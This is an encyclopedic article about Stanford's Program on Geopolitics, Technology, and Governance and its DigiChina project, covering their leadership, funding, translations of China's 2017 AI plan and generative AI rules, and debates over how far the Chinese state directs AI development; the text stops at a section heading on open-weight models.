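# Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and its work on US-China AI competition

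## The program, its people and its money

The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG) is a Stanford University research and teaching program on how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect relations between states. It is part of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), within the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Andrew Grotto, who worked on cybersecurity in the White House, lead the program. Its best-known project is DigiChina, which has translated and explained Chinese technology policy for English-language readers since 2017.

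Much of GTG's work concerns competition between the United States and China over AI. The basic Chinese documents include the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which set national goals up to 2030, and the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, data and public AI services. The central subject in US policy is export controls, government rules that ban or require a license for the export of listed goods, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. The work also involves other countries when it covers the spread of open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify) and AI sovereignty (a country's control over how people build, deploy and govern AI within its borders).

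### What the program works on

CISAC sorts GTG's research into four areas, and China is the main subject of only one of them.

The program's AI area has two projects. Researchers on one of them, AI for Peace, study how the United States and its allies can use their lead in AI to spread the benefits fairly while encouraging trustworthy use. They look at the infrastructure that richer and poorer countries would need to run AI at scale, what people in the Global South want from the technology, and how states might cooperate on security and environmental harms that cross borders. Because the project starts from an American and allied advantage, it is not neutral between the United States and China.

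The Future of Decision-Making Project studies what happens to judgment, responsibility and accountability when software informs or narrows the choices of officials in defense and crisis management. The project's workshop on June 3, 2026, CISAC's *The Future of Decision-Making* (2026), featured a panel with Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring AI into warfare, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The project is accepting submissions until December 18, 2026, according to CISAC's *Future of Decision Making* page.

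A second area, the geopolitics of technology, covers chip supply chains and how East Asian countries respond to US-China rivalry, and it includes an annual conference. The third area, which CISAC calls China and digital competition, consists of DigiChina. In the fourth, cybersecurity and international cooperation, GTG arranges Track II exchanges, where experts and former officials from different countries meet without negotiating for their governments.

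GTG also teaches. Under an early mission statement, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, it was in charge of the cyber policy specialization in Stanford's master's degree in international policy and would hold "boot camps" for congressional staff and journalists. CISAC's newer *About Us* mentions the same degree, along with professional workshops for government, industry and civil society.

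### Founding, leadership and a move without a date

Stanford launched GTG on June 6, 2019, as a "core pillar" of its new Cyber Policy Center, another center within FSI, according to New America's *New America and Stanford Cyber Policy Center Announce Collaboration for DigiChina's Future* (2019). Three other programs started there at the same time, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021): one on abuse of social media and other online services, one on democracy and the internet, and one on human rights in digital policy. Of the four, GTG dealt with competition between states.

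Grotto founded the program, and his career explains much of its shape. He had worked on nuclear weapons policy at a Washington think tank and then for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. According to CISAC's account when it hired him, he became senior adviser on technology policy to Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker in 2013. His work there included national security reviews of foreign investment in American technology companies. Lawfare's *Andrew J. Grotto* dates his next post, senior director for cyber policy on the National Security Council, from late 2015 to May 2017, so he served under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Andrew Grotto* calls him the principal architect of Trump's executive order on the cybersecurity of federal networks and says he also coordinated White House policy on the security side of AI.

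He came to Stanford in the summer of 2017 on a two-year fellowship at CISAC. At the time he told the center that officials working on cyber policy had very little scholarship or precedent to draw on, compared with the large body available to those working on nuclear proliferation or terrorism. "We don't have the luxury of waiting decades," he said. He started GTG two years later, apparently to help fill that gap.

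The program has since moved from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center to CISAC, probably between May 2022 and October 2024. Stanford appears to have announced neither the date nor a reason, so these dates come from conference notices. The notice for GTG's first East Asia conference, *Geopolitics of Technology in East Asia* (2022), was on the Cyber Policy Center's site, while the notice for the third, *DAY ONE* (2024), was on CISAC's. The Cyber Policy Center's website menu does not currently list GTG among its programs, and CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) includes it among CISAC's own. The program may have moved because both its leaders already had posts at CISAC, but this is a guess.

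Newer pages name two leaders of GTG, Andrew Grotto and Colin Kahl, but disagree on their titles. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *GTG People*, which dates from before the move, still lists only Grotto. Stanford University's *Andrew Grotto* calls him "founder and co-director", which fits the current arrangement better than "director", the title in his Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI) profile. When FSI announced that Kahl would become its director on January 1, 2026, it wrote that he had "most recently served" as GTG's faculty director, which suggested he was leaving that post. But FSI's *Colin H. Kahl*, a profile that includes news from October 2026, lists him in both jobs, so he seems to direct the institute while remaining faculty director of a program two levels below it. It is unclear when he first took on the GTG role, but in 2021 the Cyber Policy Center still named only Grotto.

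Kahl is a political scientist who was national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden from 2014 to 2017. From April 2021 to July 2023 he was under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's third-highest civilian post, where he oversaw the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which treated China as the "pacing challenge" for the American military.

Both leaders came to the subject from inside the US national security apparatus, and Stanford's description of the program reflects that. When it announced Kahl's appointment, Stanford said that GTG examines how America and its allies can "sustain their competitive edge in the global AI race". DigiChina's editor, by contrast, has warned that phrases such as "AI arms race" tend to make people settle questions before they have looked at the evidence. Both outlooks can exist in one program, and perhaps they should, but it helps to know which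 part of the program a publication comes from.

### DigiChina, from a circle of readers to a Stanford project

DigiChina began in 2017, two years before GTG, with people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who were all explaining Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to colleagues who could not read them. Graham Webster recalled in a 2020 Stanford Cyber Policy Center interview, *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, that they worked together informally at first and then approached New America, a think tank based in Washington. Webster often heard people in Washington complain that China's technology policy is all secret. He replied that the political system is often opaque, but a great deal is public for anyone who reads Chinese.

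The first publication appeared in July 2017. That year, according to DigiChina, the group produced the first complete English translation of the 2017 AI plan, and by mid-2018 it had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organizations.

Four people stand out in the early history:

- Graham Webster had reported on the Chinese internet from Beijing for CNET News. From 2012 to 2017, as CISAC's *Graham Webster* relates, he ran Track II dialogues between the United States and China for Yale Law School. He says he was "roped into" DigiChina while at Yale. He became its coordinating editor and is now its editor-in-chief, as well as a research scholar in GTG.
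- Rogier Creemers, whom Webster names as a cofounder alongside himself, is a scholar of Chinese law and governance at Leiden University in the Netherlands. New America's *Rogier Creemers* also lists him as a former fellow there. Through him the project gained a lasting partner in the Leiden Asia Centre, whose staff and students have contributed to its publications.
- Samm Sacks brought knowledge of data policy. By 2019, in a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), she was leading a DigiChina project at New America on data governance, including privacy and the transfer of data across borders. DigiChina's *Samm Sacks* describes her as a senior editor with more than a decade's work on Chinese technology policy, both for the US government and in the private sector.
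- Paul Triolo came from business consulting. In October 2017 he headed the geo-technology practice at Eurasia Group, a firm that advises clients on political risk. Domain Mondo (2017), a blog, lists him with Sacks and Webster on a panel about China's digital plans. His formal title at DigiChina, if he had one, is hard to pin down, but he was still contributing in May 2025.

Accounts differ on when DigiChina "moved to Stanford" because the move took more than two years. On June 6, 2019, the day GTG opened, New America and Stanford made DigiChina a joint project. Ian Wallace, who ran New America's cybersecurity work, said DigiChina needed a university partner to reach its potential. New work began to appear at Stanford only in March 2021, and in October 2021 the Stanford site republished everything back to 2017, according to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina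 publications* (2021). Webster's biography uses the 2019 date.

In 2020 Webster reported more than 40 contributors and more than 80 translations and analyses. He hoped to build a searchable database of original documents, add background entries on Chinese institutions and legal terms, and hire more editors and researchers if funding allowed.

The staff has not grown as he hoped. DigiChina's People page now lists two people, Webster and Johanna Costigan, the editor-at-large. Publication has also slowed. The newsletter archive lists at least six issues for 2023, two for 2024 and two for 2025 up to November. In June 2026 the newest item on the home page was still an assessment of China's open-weight models dated December 16, 2025. Newsletter counts are a crude measure of output, since a long report takes more work than a short translation, and CISAC still lists DigiChina among GTG's projects.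 But anyone who relies on DigiChina to follow Chinese AI policy week by week will find long gaps.

GTG as a whole has been more active. On June 17, 2026, for example, it held a workshop on AI sovereignty with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The Freeman Spogli Institute has published conclusions that draw on the workshop.

### Who pays

DigiChina's finances are easier to trace than GTG's. In June 2018, DigiChina received its first large grant, $250,000, from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. Tim Hwang, the fund's executive director, wrote in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum". He wanted the money to enlarge an archive that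 volunteer translators had started.

The Ford Foundation took over as the main supporter. Its grant *Core support for the Cyber Policy Center's DigiChina Project* provided $350,000 for July 2020 to June 2022, which Webster said at the time would "keep the lights on for two years". A second grant, *Core support for the Center for International Security and Cooperation*, provided $485,000 for September 2024 to August 2026 to encourage "better-informed policy positions" on advanced technology in China. This grant went to CISAC, another sign that the program had changed centers by then.

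The second record names neither DigiChina nor GTG, but DigiChina says its major funding comes from Ford. Because DigiChina is the part of CISAC devoted entirely to Chinese technology policy, at least some of the $485,000 very probably went there. The three grants total $1,085,000 over eight years. Ford's latest averages about $240,000 a year, which would pay for little more than the two people on the masthead. It is unclear who covered the costs between June 2022 and September 2024, or what, if anything, replaced the second Ford grant when it ended in August 2026.

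GTG's clearest outside funder is the Korea Foundation, a South Korean public body that promotes ties with other countries. It has sponsored the East Asia conference since 2022, according to *4th Annual Geopolitics of Technology in East Asia Conference* (van Draanen Glismann, Chapman and Grotto, 2026), which does not give an amount. South Korea is a major chip producer with a direct interest in the conference's subject. In 2021 the Cyber Policy Center thanked 14 supporters, including the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation. It did not break the list down by program, so it is unclear whether any of that money reached GTG. Stanford does not appear to publish a budget for the program.

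Grotto also has business interests outside the university. In 2023, *AJ Grotto*, an event biography from the cybersecurity company Fortinet, listed him as president and chief executive of Sagewood Global Strategies, which advises on technology policy and risk. It also listed him as a board member of Slamfire Inc./Turtle Rock Studios, a video game subsidiary of Tencent, and an advisory board member of Cygnvs. Tencent, the Chinese internet group behind WeChat, also develops AI models. The Org's *Andrew Grotto*, an undated directory entry, still shows him at Turtle Rock and Sagewood, but such entries can go uncorrected for years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Andrew Grotto*, he advises technology companies, including competitors of Microsoft.

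The consulting therefore looks current, but the board seat is certain only for 2023. The seat matters because GTG analyzes Chinese technology companies' strategies as well as Chinese government policy, and a director of a Tencent subsidiary has a stake in how Washington treats Tencent. Nothing public suggests that the seat has influenced GTG's research, and Webster, not Grotto, edits DigiChina. But Grotto's biographies on Stanford's sites describe his government service in detail and mention neither Sagewood nor Tencent.

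## Translating China's AI plans and rules

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its AI plan on July 20, 2017, and DigiChina published a full English translation on August 1. The translators were Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, a researcher on Chinese military technology. John Costello, a fellow at New America, suggested improvements. In their introduction to *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the translators called the plan "aspirational". The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, each with a target for the size of the industry.

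| By | Overall goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Reach world-leading levels and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

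A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion in 2017. Under the same three steps, China was to have ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial set of AI laws and a way to assess security by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. The drafters also listed what China lacked, including original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The choice of English words matters most in the 2030 goal. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the phrase "world's primary AI innovation center" attention-grabbing. The Chinese trade magazine 中国经贸聚焦 used "premier global AI innovation center" in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017). The Chinese adjective is 主要 (*zhuyao*), which means "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world center for AI innovation" is also a possible reading. "Premier"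 implies that China would rank first, which "a major center" does not. The phrase "world-leading levels" elsewhere in the sentence favors the stronger reading, but someone reading only the English would not know that the translators had a choice.

The word 安全 (*anquan*), which appears throughout Chinese AI policy, is also hard to translate because it covers both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's translators used both senses, writing "safe, reliable, and controllable" for the development of AI and "secure and controllable" for its applications. A reader who searches the English for "AI safety" will therefore miss some passages and may read too much into others.

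### From goals to principles

In December 2017, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set engineering targets for the first step in a three-year action plan. The following month, DigiChina published *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), edited by Webster, with Triolo and Kania's translation of the plan. By 2020, facial recognition in complex moving scenes was to be right more than 90% of the time, and Chinese speech recognition was to average 96% accuracy. Chips for neural networks in the cloud were to reach 128 trillion calculations per second. Outsiders can check these targets more easily than a goal such as "primary center".

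Several groups translated later documents. DigiChina published excerpts from a 2018 white paper on AI standardization by a government standards institute, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later translated the full paper. CSET also translated the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, and the ethical norms that a government expert committee issued the same year. Under those norms, people should be able to refuse an AI service or stop using it at any time, but the norms carry no penalties. For the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025), CSET translated the general outline and DigiChina translated the detailed plan for "informatization", the official term for spreading digital technology through government and the economy.

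### The binding rules

The CAC led the writing of binding rules, one kind of AI at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the software behind news feeds, search rankings and similar services. Creemers, Webster and Helen Toner of CSET translated these rules for DigiChina. Rules on "deep synthesis", or media made or altered by AI, followed in January 2023. China Law Translate, a site founded by the Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum, published the final version in English.

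The two sets of rules overlap. According to Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023), the deep synthesis rules already covered text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and the recommendation rules were broader still. Yet on April 11, 2023, three months after the deep synthesis rules took effect, the CAC proposed a third set, for generative AI.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained the repetition in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert comments on the draft. The CAC had written the deep synthesis rules with faked audio and video in mind, and then ChatGPT made text the pressing problem. He called the Chinese approach "vertical", with separate rules for separate applications, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which covers most uses at once. Regulators have to respond to each new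 product, but they can reuse their tools. For example, the recommendation rules had created a filing system through which developers disclose how they trained their algorithms, and the CAC included it in the later rules.

### One rule, before and after

The generative AI rules took effect on August 15, 2023. Before then, regulators changed several of the draft's duties that would have burdened developers most. The draft wording below comes from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final wording comes from China Law Translate's version, as copied in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies.

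| | April 2023 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase those qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable |
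| Scope | Research, development and use of products, as well as services to the public | Services to the public; research, development and use without a public service are exempt |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine specific to these rules |

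The change on training data matters because nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true. Toner had warned that Chinese developers would struggle to assemble large enough datasets under the draft. On output, Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out that language models learn patterns and have no built-in way to check whether something is true. The final rules replaced both guarantees with a duty to make an effort, which a company can meet and a regulator can still enforce. Training data must still come from lawful sources, and the bans on infringing intellectual property and misusing personal information remain.

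Toner had also asked whether a laboratory would have to follow the rules before it released anything, and the new scope settled this. It also helped companies that wanted AI only for internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* had noted that the draft left "the public" undefined, whereas the two earlier sets of rules applied whoever the customer was.

Regulators changed the political requirements much less. Both versions require content to follow socialist values and ban calls to overthrow the political system or split the country. Regulators also kept a provision that treats companies offering their models through a programming interface as providers responsible for content, which Toner expected to cause practical problems. Someone who read only the final rules would see a demanding regulation but would not know that the government had just dropped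 its hardest technical demands and kept the political ones. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other government bodies, including the planning agency and the science and industry ministries, joined it in issuing the final version. Their involvement may explain the softer terms, though neither version includes an explanation.

Different people translated the two versions, so some differences exist only in English. For example, DigiChina's "veracity" and China Law Translate's "truth" are the same Chinese word. The change from guarantee to effort appears in the Chinese too, where the draft has 保证 ("ensure") and the final rules have 增强 ("strengthen"). DigiChina prints the Chinese under its translation, so readers of Chinese can check it.

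### Standards, data laws and a missing AI law

The phrase "effective measures" is vague, and a technical committee called TC260 supplied much of the detail. In February 2024 it published basic safety requirements for generative AI, which CSET translated. Under these requirements, developers should sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They should also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their model should refuse at least 95% of the questions listed as ones it should not answer. The requirements became a national standard in 2025. The standard is officially voluntary, but companies use it to prepare the security assessment that the binding rules require, so developers may learn more from it than from the rules.

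The committee's work is separate from China's campaign to shape standards abroad. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) attributes the total to the market regulator and divides it into 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries.

The AI rules build on three broader laws: the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. DigiChina translated all three. The generative AI rules cite them as their legal basis and rely on them for penalties. The laws also gave the CAC, which began as an office for online content, authority over network security, data exports and privacy. Rules on labeling AI-made content took effect in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with an article on AI took effect in January 2026.

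China still has no general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council planned to submit a draft to the legislature that year, according to Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023). Scholars have written their own drafts, which are not government texts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in August 2023. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, arranged the translation in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), which notes that DigiChina's editors did not check it for accuracy. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* translates another scholars' draft, which would also apply to activities abroad that affect China's national security. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI expected the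 official process to be long.

He was right. The State Council promised in May 2026 to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but none of the 14 bills due for submission is an AI law, according to the full list translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that an official at the planning agency repeated the promise on November 3. Three days later, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the legislature's standing committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed several laws, on subjects from corruption to Antarctica, but no AI law.

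It is unclear whether the government wants a single statute. The legal guide Chambers describes a shift away from one, toward AI provisions within the existing legal system. The official's reference to "comprehensive legislation" does not settle the question, because 立法, the word translated as "legislation", can mean a particular law or lawmaking in general.

### How DigiChina works

The credits on the April 2023 draft show the usual method. Seaton Huang, Toner, Zac Haluza and Creemers translated it, Webster edited, and during editing they compared their text with China Law Translate's. Square brackets mark the translators' additions, such as "[mainland]" before "territory" where the Chinese leaves it unstated. The page includes a link to the official source, an archived copy and the full Chinese text. In 2017 the translators took responsibility for any errors and gave an address for corrections.

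CSET divides the labor differently. It hired a translation company to translate the *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, an education ministry document that followed the 2017 plan, and had its translation lead, Ben Murphy, edit the result. That arrangement probably suits a steady flow of long documents better, but DigiChina's translators often go on to analyze the text themselves, and they know which phrases matter. The groups also help each other. Murphy and Creemers both contributed to Concordia AI's translation of the model law.

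All of DigiChina's translations are free to read, and some subjects have topic guides. The guide to the Personal Information Protection Law links to translations and analysis from the law's whole history, so readers can repeat the kind of comparison made above for generative AI. Consistent vocabulary makes such comparisons easier. DigiChina writes "personal information handler" where European lawyers would say "data controller", which sounds odd but keeps readers from assuming that the Chinese term has the European meaning.

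### What the CAC does with its powers

DigiChina's own work on the CAC is the best evidence that translation is not enough. Its 2022 paper *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* begins with DiDi, the ride-hailing company. On July 2, 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review. Chinese law at the time did not require DiDi to get approval for the listing. Eight days later, the CAC proposed a rule that would require such reviews in future.

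The review should have taken 45 days, or three and a half months at most in a disputed case. It took more than a year and ended with a $1.2 billion fine. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies could not learn from it where the limits were. Even a perfect translation of every relevant law would have given a reader little reason to expect any of this.

This is partly because the CAC is both a state regulator and, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The State Council lists it under the party's Central Committee, outside the ordinary government. DigiChina found that it published no budget, organization chart or annual report on access to information, though Chinese agencies normally publish all three. It is unclear whether anyone can sue it. A court in Harbin ruled in 2019 that the local branch was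 not an administrative body open to lawsuits, but the Shanghai branch was a defendant in 2020 and seems not to have objected. DigiChina's article dates from August 2022, and its account of procedure is partly out of date because new enforcement procedures came into force in June 2023.

Critics could go further and argue that published texts are the wrong place to look. China Digital Times' *Cyberspace Administration of China* points to 718 leaked instructions on managing content that the video platform LeTV received between March 2017 and March 2020, which no collection of official translations would contain. Readers would also learn little from the texts about rivalry inside the government. According to the Lowy Institute, the CAC struggled in its early years to rein in better-funded bodies such as the Ministry of Public Security. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, examined what the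 state builds and pays for, from power plants to university places, rather than relying only on a close reading of policy documents.

Webster concedes much of this. He told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China, that the government would not need a particular legal provision to get data from Huawei. His narrower argument for reading the rules is that most of the data rules under discussion had a fairly clear purpose, to protect people from careless companies and criminals, and that foreigners who treated each clause as a hidden instrument of control misread them. The DiDi case also supports him in a way, because DigiChina's writers had to know the CAC's rules to show that it had gone beyond them. But the objection holds for censorship, where the important orders are secret.

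### Readers, and competition from machines

The translation of the 2017 plan has the widest documented use. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the U.S. Air Force's research institute on the Chinese military, republished the translation and its introduction as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, cited the translation in its report on AI and national security. *China AI Strategy*, from DataGovHub at George Washington University, summarizes the plan from the same English text. A Florida State University computer science site hosts the original PDF, New America's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

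The Foundation for Law and International Affairs, a legal nonprofit, also published an English version, *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

For later rules, readers use translations from both DigiChina and China Law Translate. The Australian National University's archive has DigiChina's translation of the April 2023 draft and China Law Translate's version of the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations* uses China Law Translate's version of the draft and mentions DigiChina's as an alternative. All this shows that people in government and universities read the translations, but it is much harder to establish whether an official ever decided something differently as a result.

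Machine translation now threatens to replace the basic service of putting these documents into English. It was already in use in 2023, with visible mistakes. An English copy of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) on a law firm's site has "make No. 15" instead of "Order No. 15", because 令 can mean either. An automatic translation on the forum LessWrong, *Cyberspace Administration of China draft of regulation* (2023), translated the name of the Cybersecurity Law as "Network Security Law", so a reader could end up searching for a law that does not exist under that name.

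In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated an essay by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on the phrase "limited evidence". Both made a subtle error. Their Chinese meant there was some evidence, but in academic English the phrase usually means there is too little to support the claim. She still found ChatGPT useful to consult about wording, as she might consult a colleague.

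Those tests are old, and today's models would probably get all three examples right. For anyone who wants to know what a new Chinese regulation contains, a machine translation within minutes is likely to be more useful than a careful one a week later. The case for DigiChina now depends more on choosing which documents matter, explaining the terms and checking the result. Checking still matters, as AGORA's entry for the final generative AI rules shows. Its machine-written summary, marked as awaiting review, includes a requirement that providers "ensure content accuracy", but regulators had removed that guarantee.

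## How far the Chinese state directs AI development

Most of DigiChina's contributors think the Chinese government sets broad goals, trains engineers, subsidizes computing power and buys AI systems, while companies decide which models to build. Foreign readers often take the 2017 AI plan for a list of orders that Chinese companies carry out, because it sets deadlines and targets for industry size, but these contributors think that is wrong. Their case is fairly strong for language models and weaker for chips, where the state spends most heavily. Some analysts elsewhere think central control is growing.

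### Was the 2017 plan a command?

DigiChina's first special report, *AI Policy and China*, came out in October 2019 with work by 14 specialists. In the introduction, the editors recall that the four translators of China's national AI plan had variously described it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", a bureaucratic maneuver by its drafters, or a detailed program that might put China ahead of the United States. The editors added that the drafters might admit that their targets were "educated guesses".

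People who read the plan as a command can cite the "national AI team". DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), by Benjamin Larsen, explains that the science ministry gave four companies a field each in November 2017: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime got computer vision in 2018, and by August 2019 the team had 15 members. Members gained access to public hospital data, courts and surveillance systems. In return they had to share tools with smaller companies and report to the ministry every year.

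Larsen nevertheless thought the companies would probably have built such platforms without central planning, and many of them competed in each other's assigned fields. The government data may also have been less useful than it sounds. Cheng and Lim (2025) found that legal and institutional limits apply to such data in China, and that AI companies often have reasons to prefer other sources.

Local governments also had a good deal of freedom. In DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), Thomas Lehmann describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry set up in 2018. The program behind it had no major public document and no stated targets, so nobody could say whether it was succeeding. The academy planned to fund 300 researchers over three years and let them choose their own projects, apart from topics on an unpublished list. Only four of the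 first 65 researchers worked in the private sector. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, likewise stresses that local governments carry much of the responsibility for AI and have different interests and capacities.

The state can use funding to influence a company's plans without giving it orders. Jordan Schneider, in DigiChina's *Could an 'AI Winter' Be on the Horizon for China?* (2019), quotes a media executive who advised startups short of cash to study government documents "from top to bottom" and reshape themselves to fit. A startup could get subsidies approaching $1 million after a year of operation.

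Two years after the plan, Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner found in DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019) that Chinese researchers still depended on Google's and Facebook's programming tools and on Nvidia's chips. Baidu's alternative, PaddlePaddle, trailed the American tools by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Laskai and Toner thought that US restrictions on the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018, and perhaps on Huawei in 2019, had done much to persuade Chinese companies that they needed their own technology base.

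Chinese experts have argued publicly about the state's role in AI. In DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019), Mei Nelson reports that the economist Xu Chenggang criticized state-run research for rewarding the number of papers over their quality. He wanted experts and venture capitalists to decide what to fund. Xu is still skeptical, and in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), he and Guo blame weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. The rise of DeepSeek, a private company, fits his 2019 argument fairly well but makes the newer one harder to defend.

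Karman Lucero's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (DigiChina, 2020) argued that tighter party control could frighten officials into doing nothing, especially because at least 15 central agencies had helped draft China's AI plan. That did not happen with AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) brought three sets of binding rules into force between March 2022 and August 2023.

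### Eight readings of one speech

In DigiChina's Forum series, the editors ask several specialists a question about a recent event and publish their short, signed answers together. The contributors do not reply to each other, so readers have to find the disagreements themselves. Webster adds an introduction and notes on translation.

In late April 2025, Xi Jinping led the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, in its first study session on AI since 2018. On May 5, DigiChina published a *Forum* on his message to the group, with contributions from Kristy Loke, Paul Triolo, Helen Toner, Johanna Costigan, Scott Singer, Gabriel Wagner, Jason Zhou and Kevin Neville. They relied mainly on a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, which provides little evidence of what Xi thinks.

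Loke saw a balance in which the government would supply money and organization and the market would produce the breakthroughs. Triolo put more weight on Xi's call to concentrate efforts on chips and basic software, which he read as a response to an existential threat. Neville thought China was reacting to pressures that every large country faces.

The translation of 新型举国体制, the term for the official approach, affects this argument. Loke uses "new whole-of-nation", which suggests wartime mobilization. CSET's translators chose "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", which could describe a management reform.

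The contributors also differed on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. Toner noticed that the summary mentioned neither AGI nor language models, and that the invited expert came from an older branch of the field. Loke thought Beijing wanted to win through wide adoption. Costigan found that officials tacitly favored AGI, provided it was useful and reasonably safe.

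On safety, Singer called Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks" his most direct yet and expected regulation soon. Wagner and Zhou agreed "unprecedented" was new but thought Xi had mostly repeated existing priorities with more emphasis. Their view has held up better so far, since China has added rules on specific subjects but no general AI law.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disagrees with most of this. He calls AGI a top priority of an "increasingly centralized" planning system and cites a Beijing institute that the city and the science ministry have backed since 2020. The March 2026 five-year plan only modestly supports his view. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on that plan, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. But Costigan found only a brief line about exploring paths toward "general-purpose" AI, and nothing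 on AGI in the government's annual work report. Johnson could fairly answer that published plans are a poor guide to priorities the government doesn't publicize.

### What Chinese officials call an agent

DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) entry on "agentic AI" (systems that take actions for a user) covers two groups of Chinese words. One group uses 代理 (*daili*), a proxy or representative who acts on someone's behalf. The other includes 智能体 (*zhinengti*), an "intelligent entity" that need not act for anyone. The English word "agent" covers both senses. The difference could matter in law, because a proxy implies a person behind it who might be responsible. Usage was still unsettled, and a government research institute used both kinds of term in the same 2024 report.

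The entry's description of regulation specific to agents as "nascent" is now out of date. On May 8, 2026, three agencies including the CAC issued guidelines on "intelligent agents", according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). That English title could be a translation of either Chinese term.

### Four families of open-weight models

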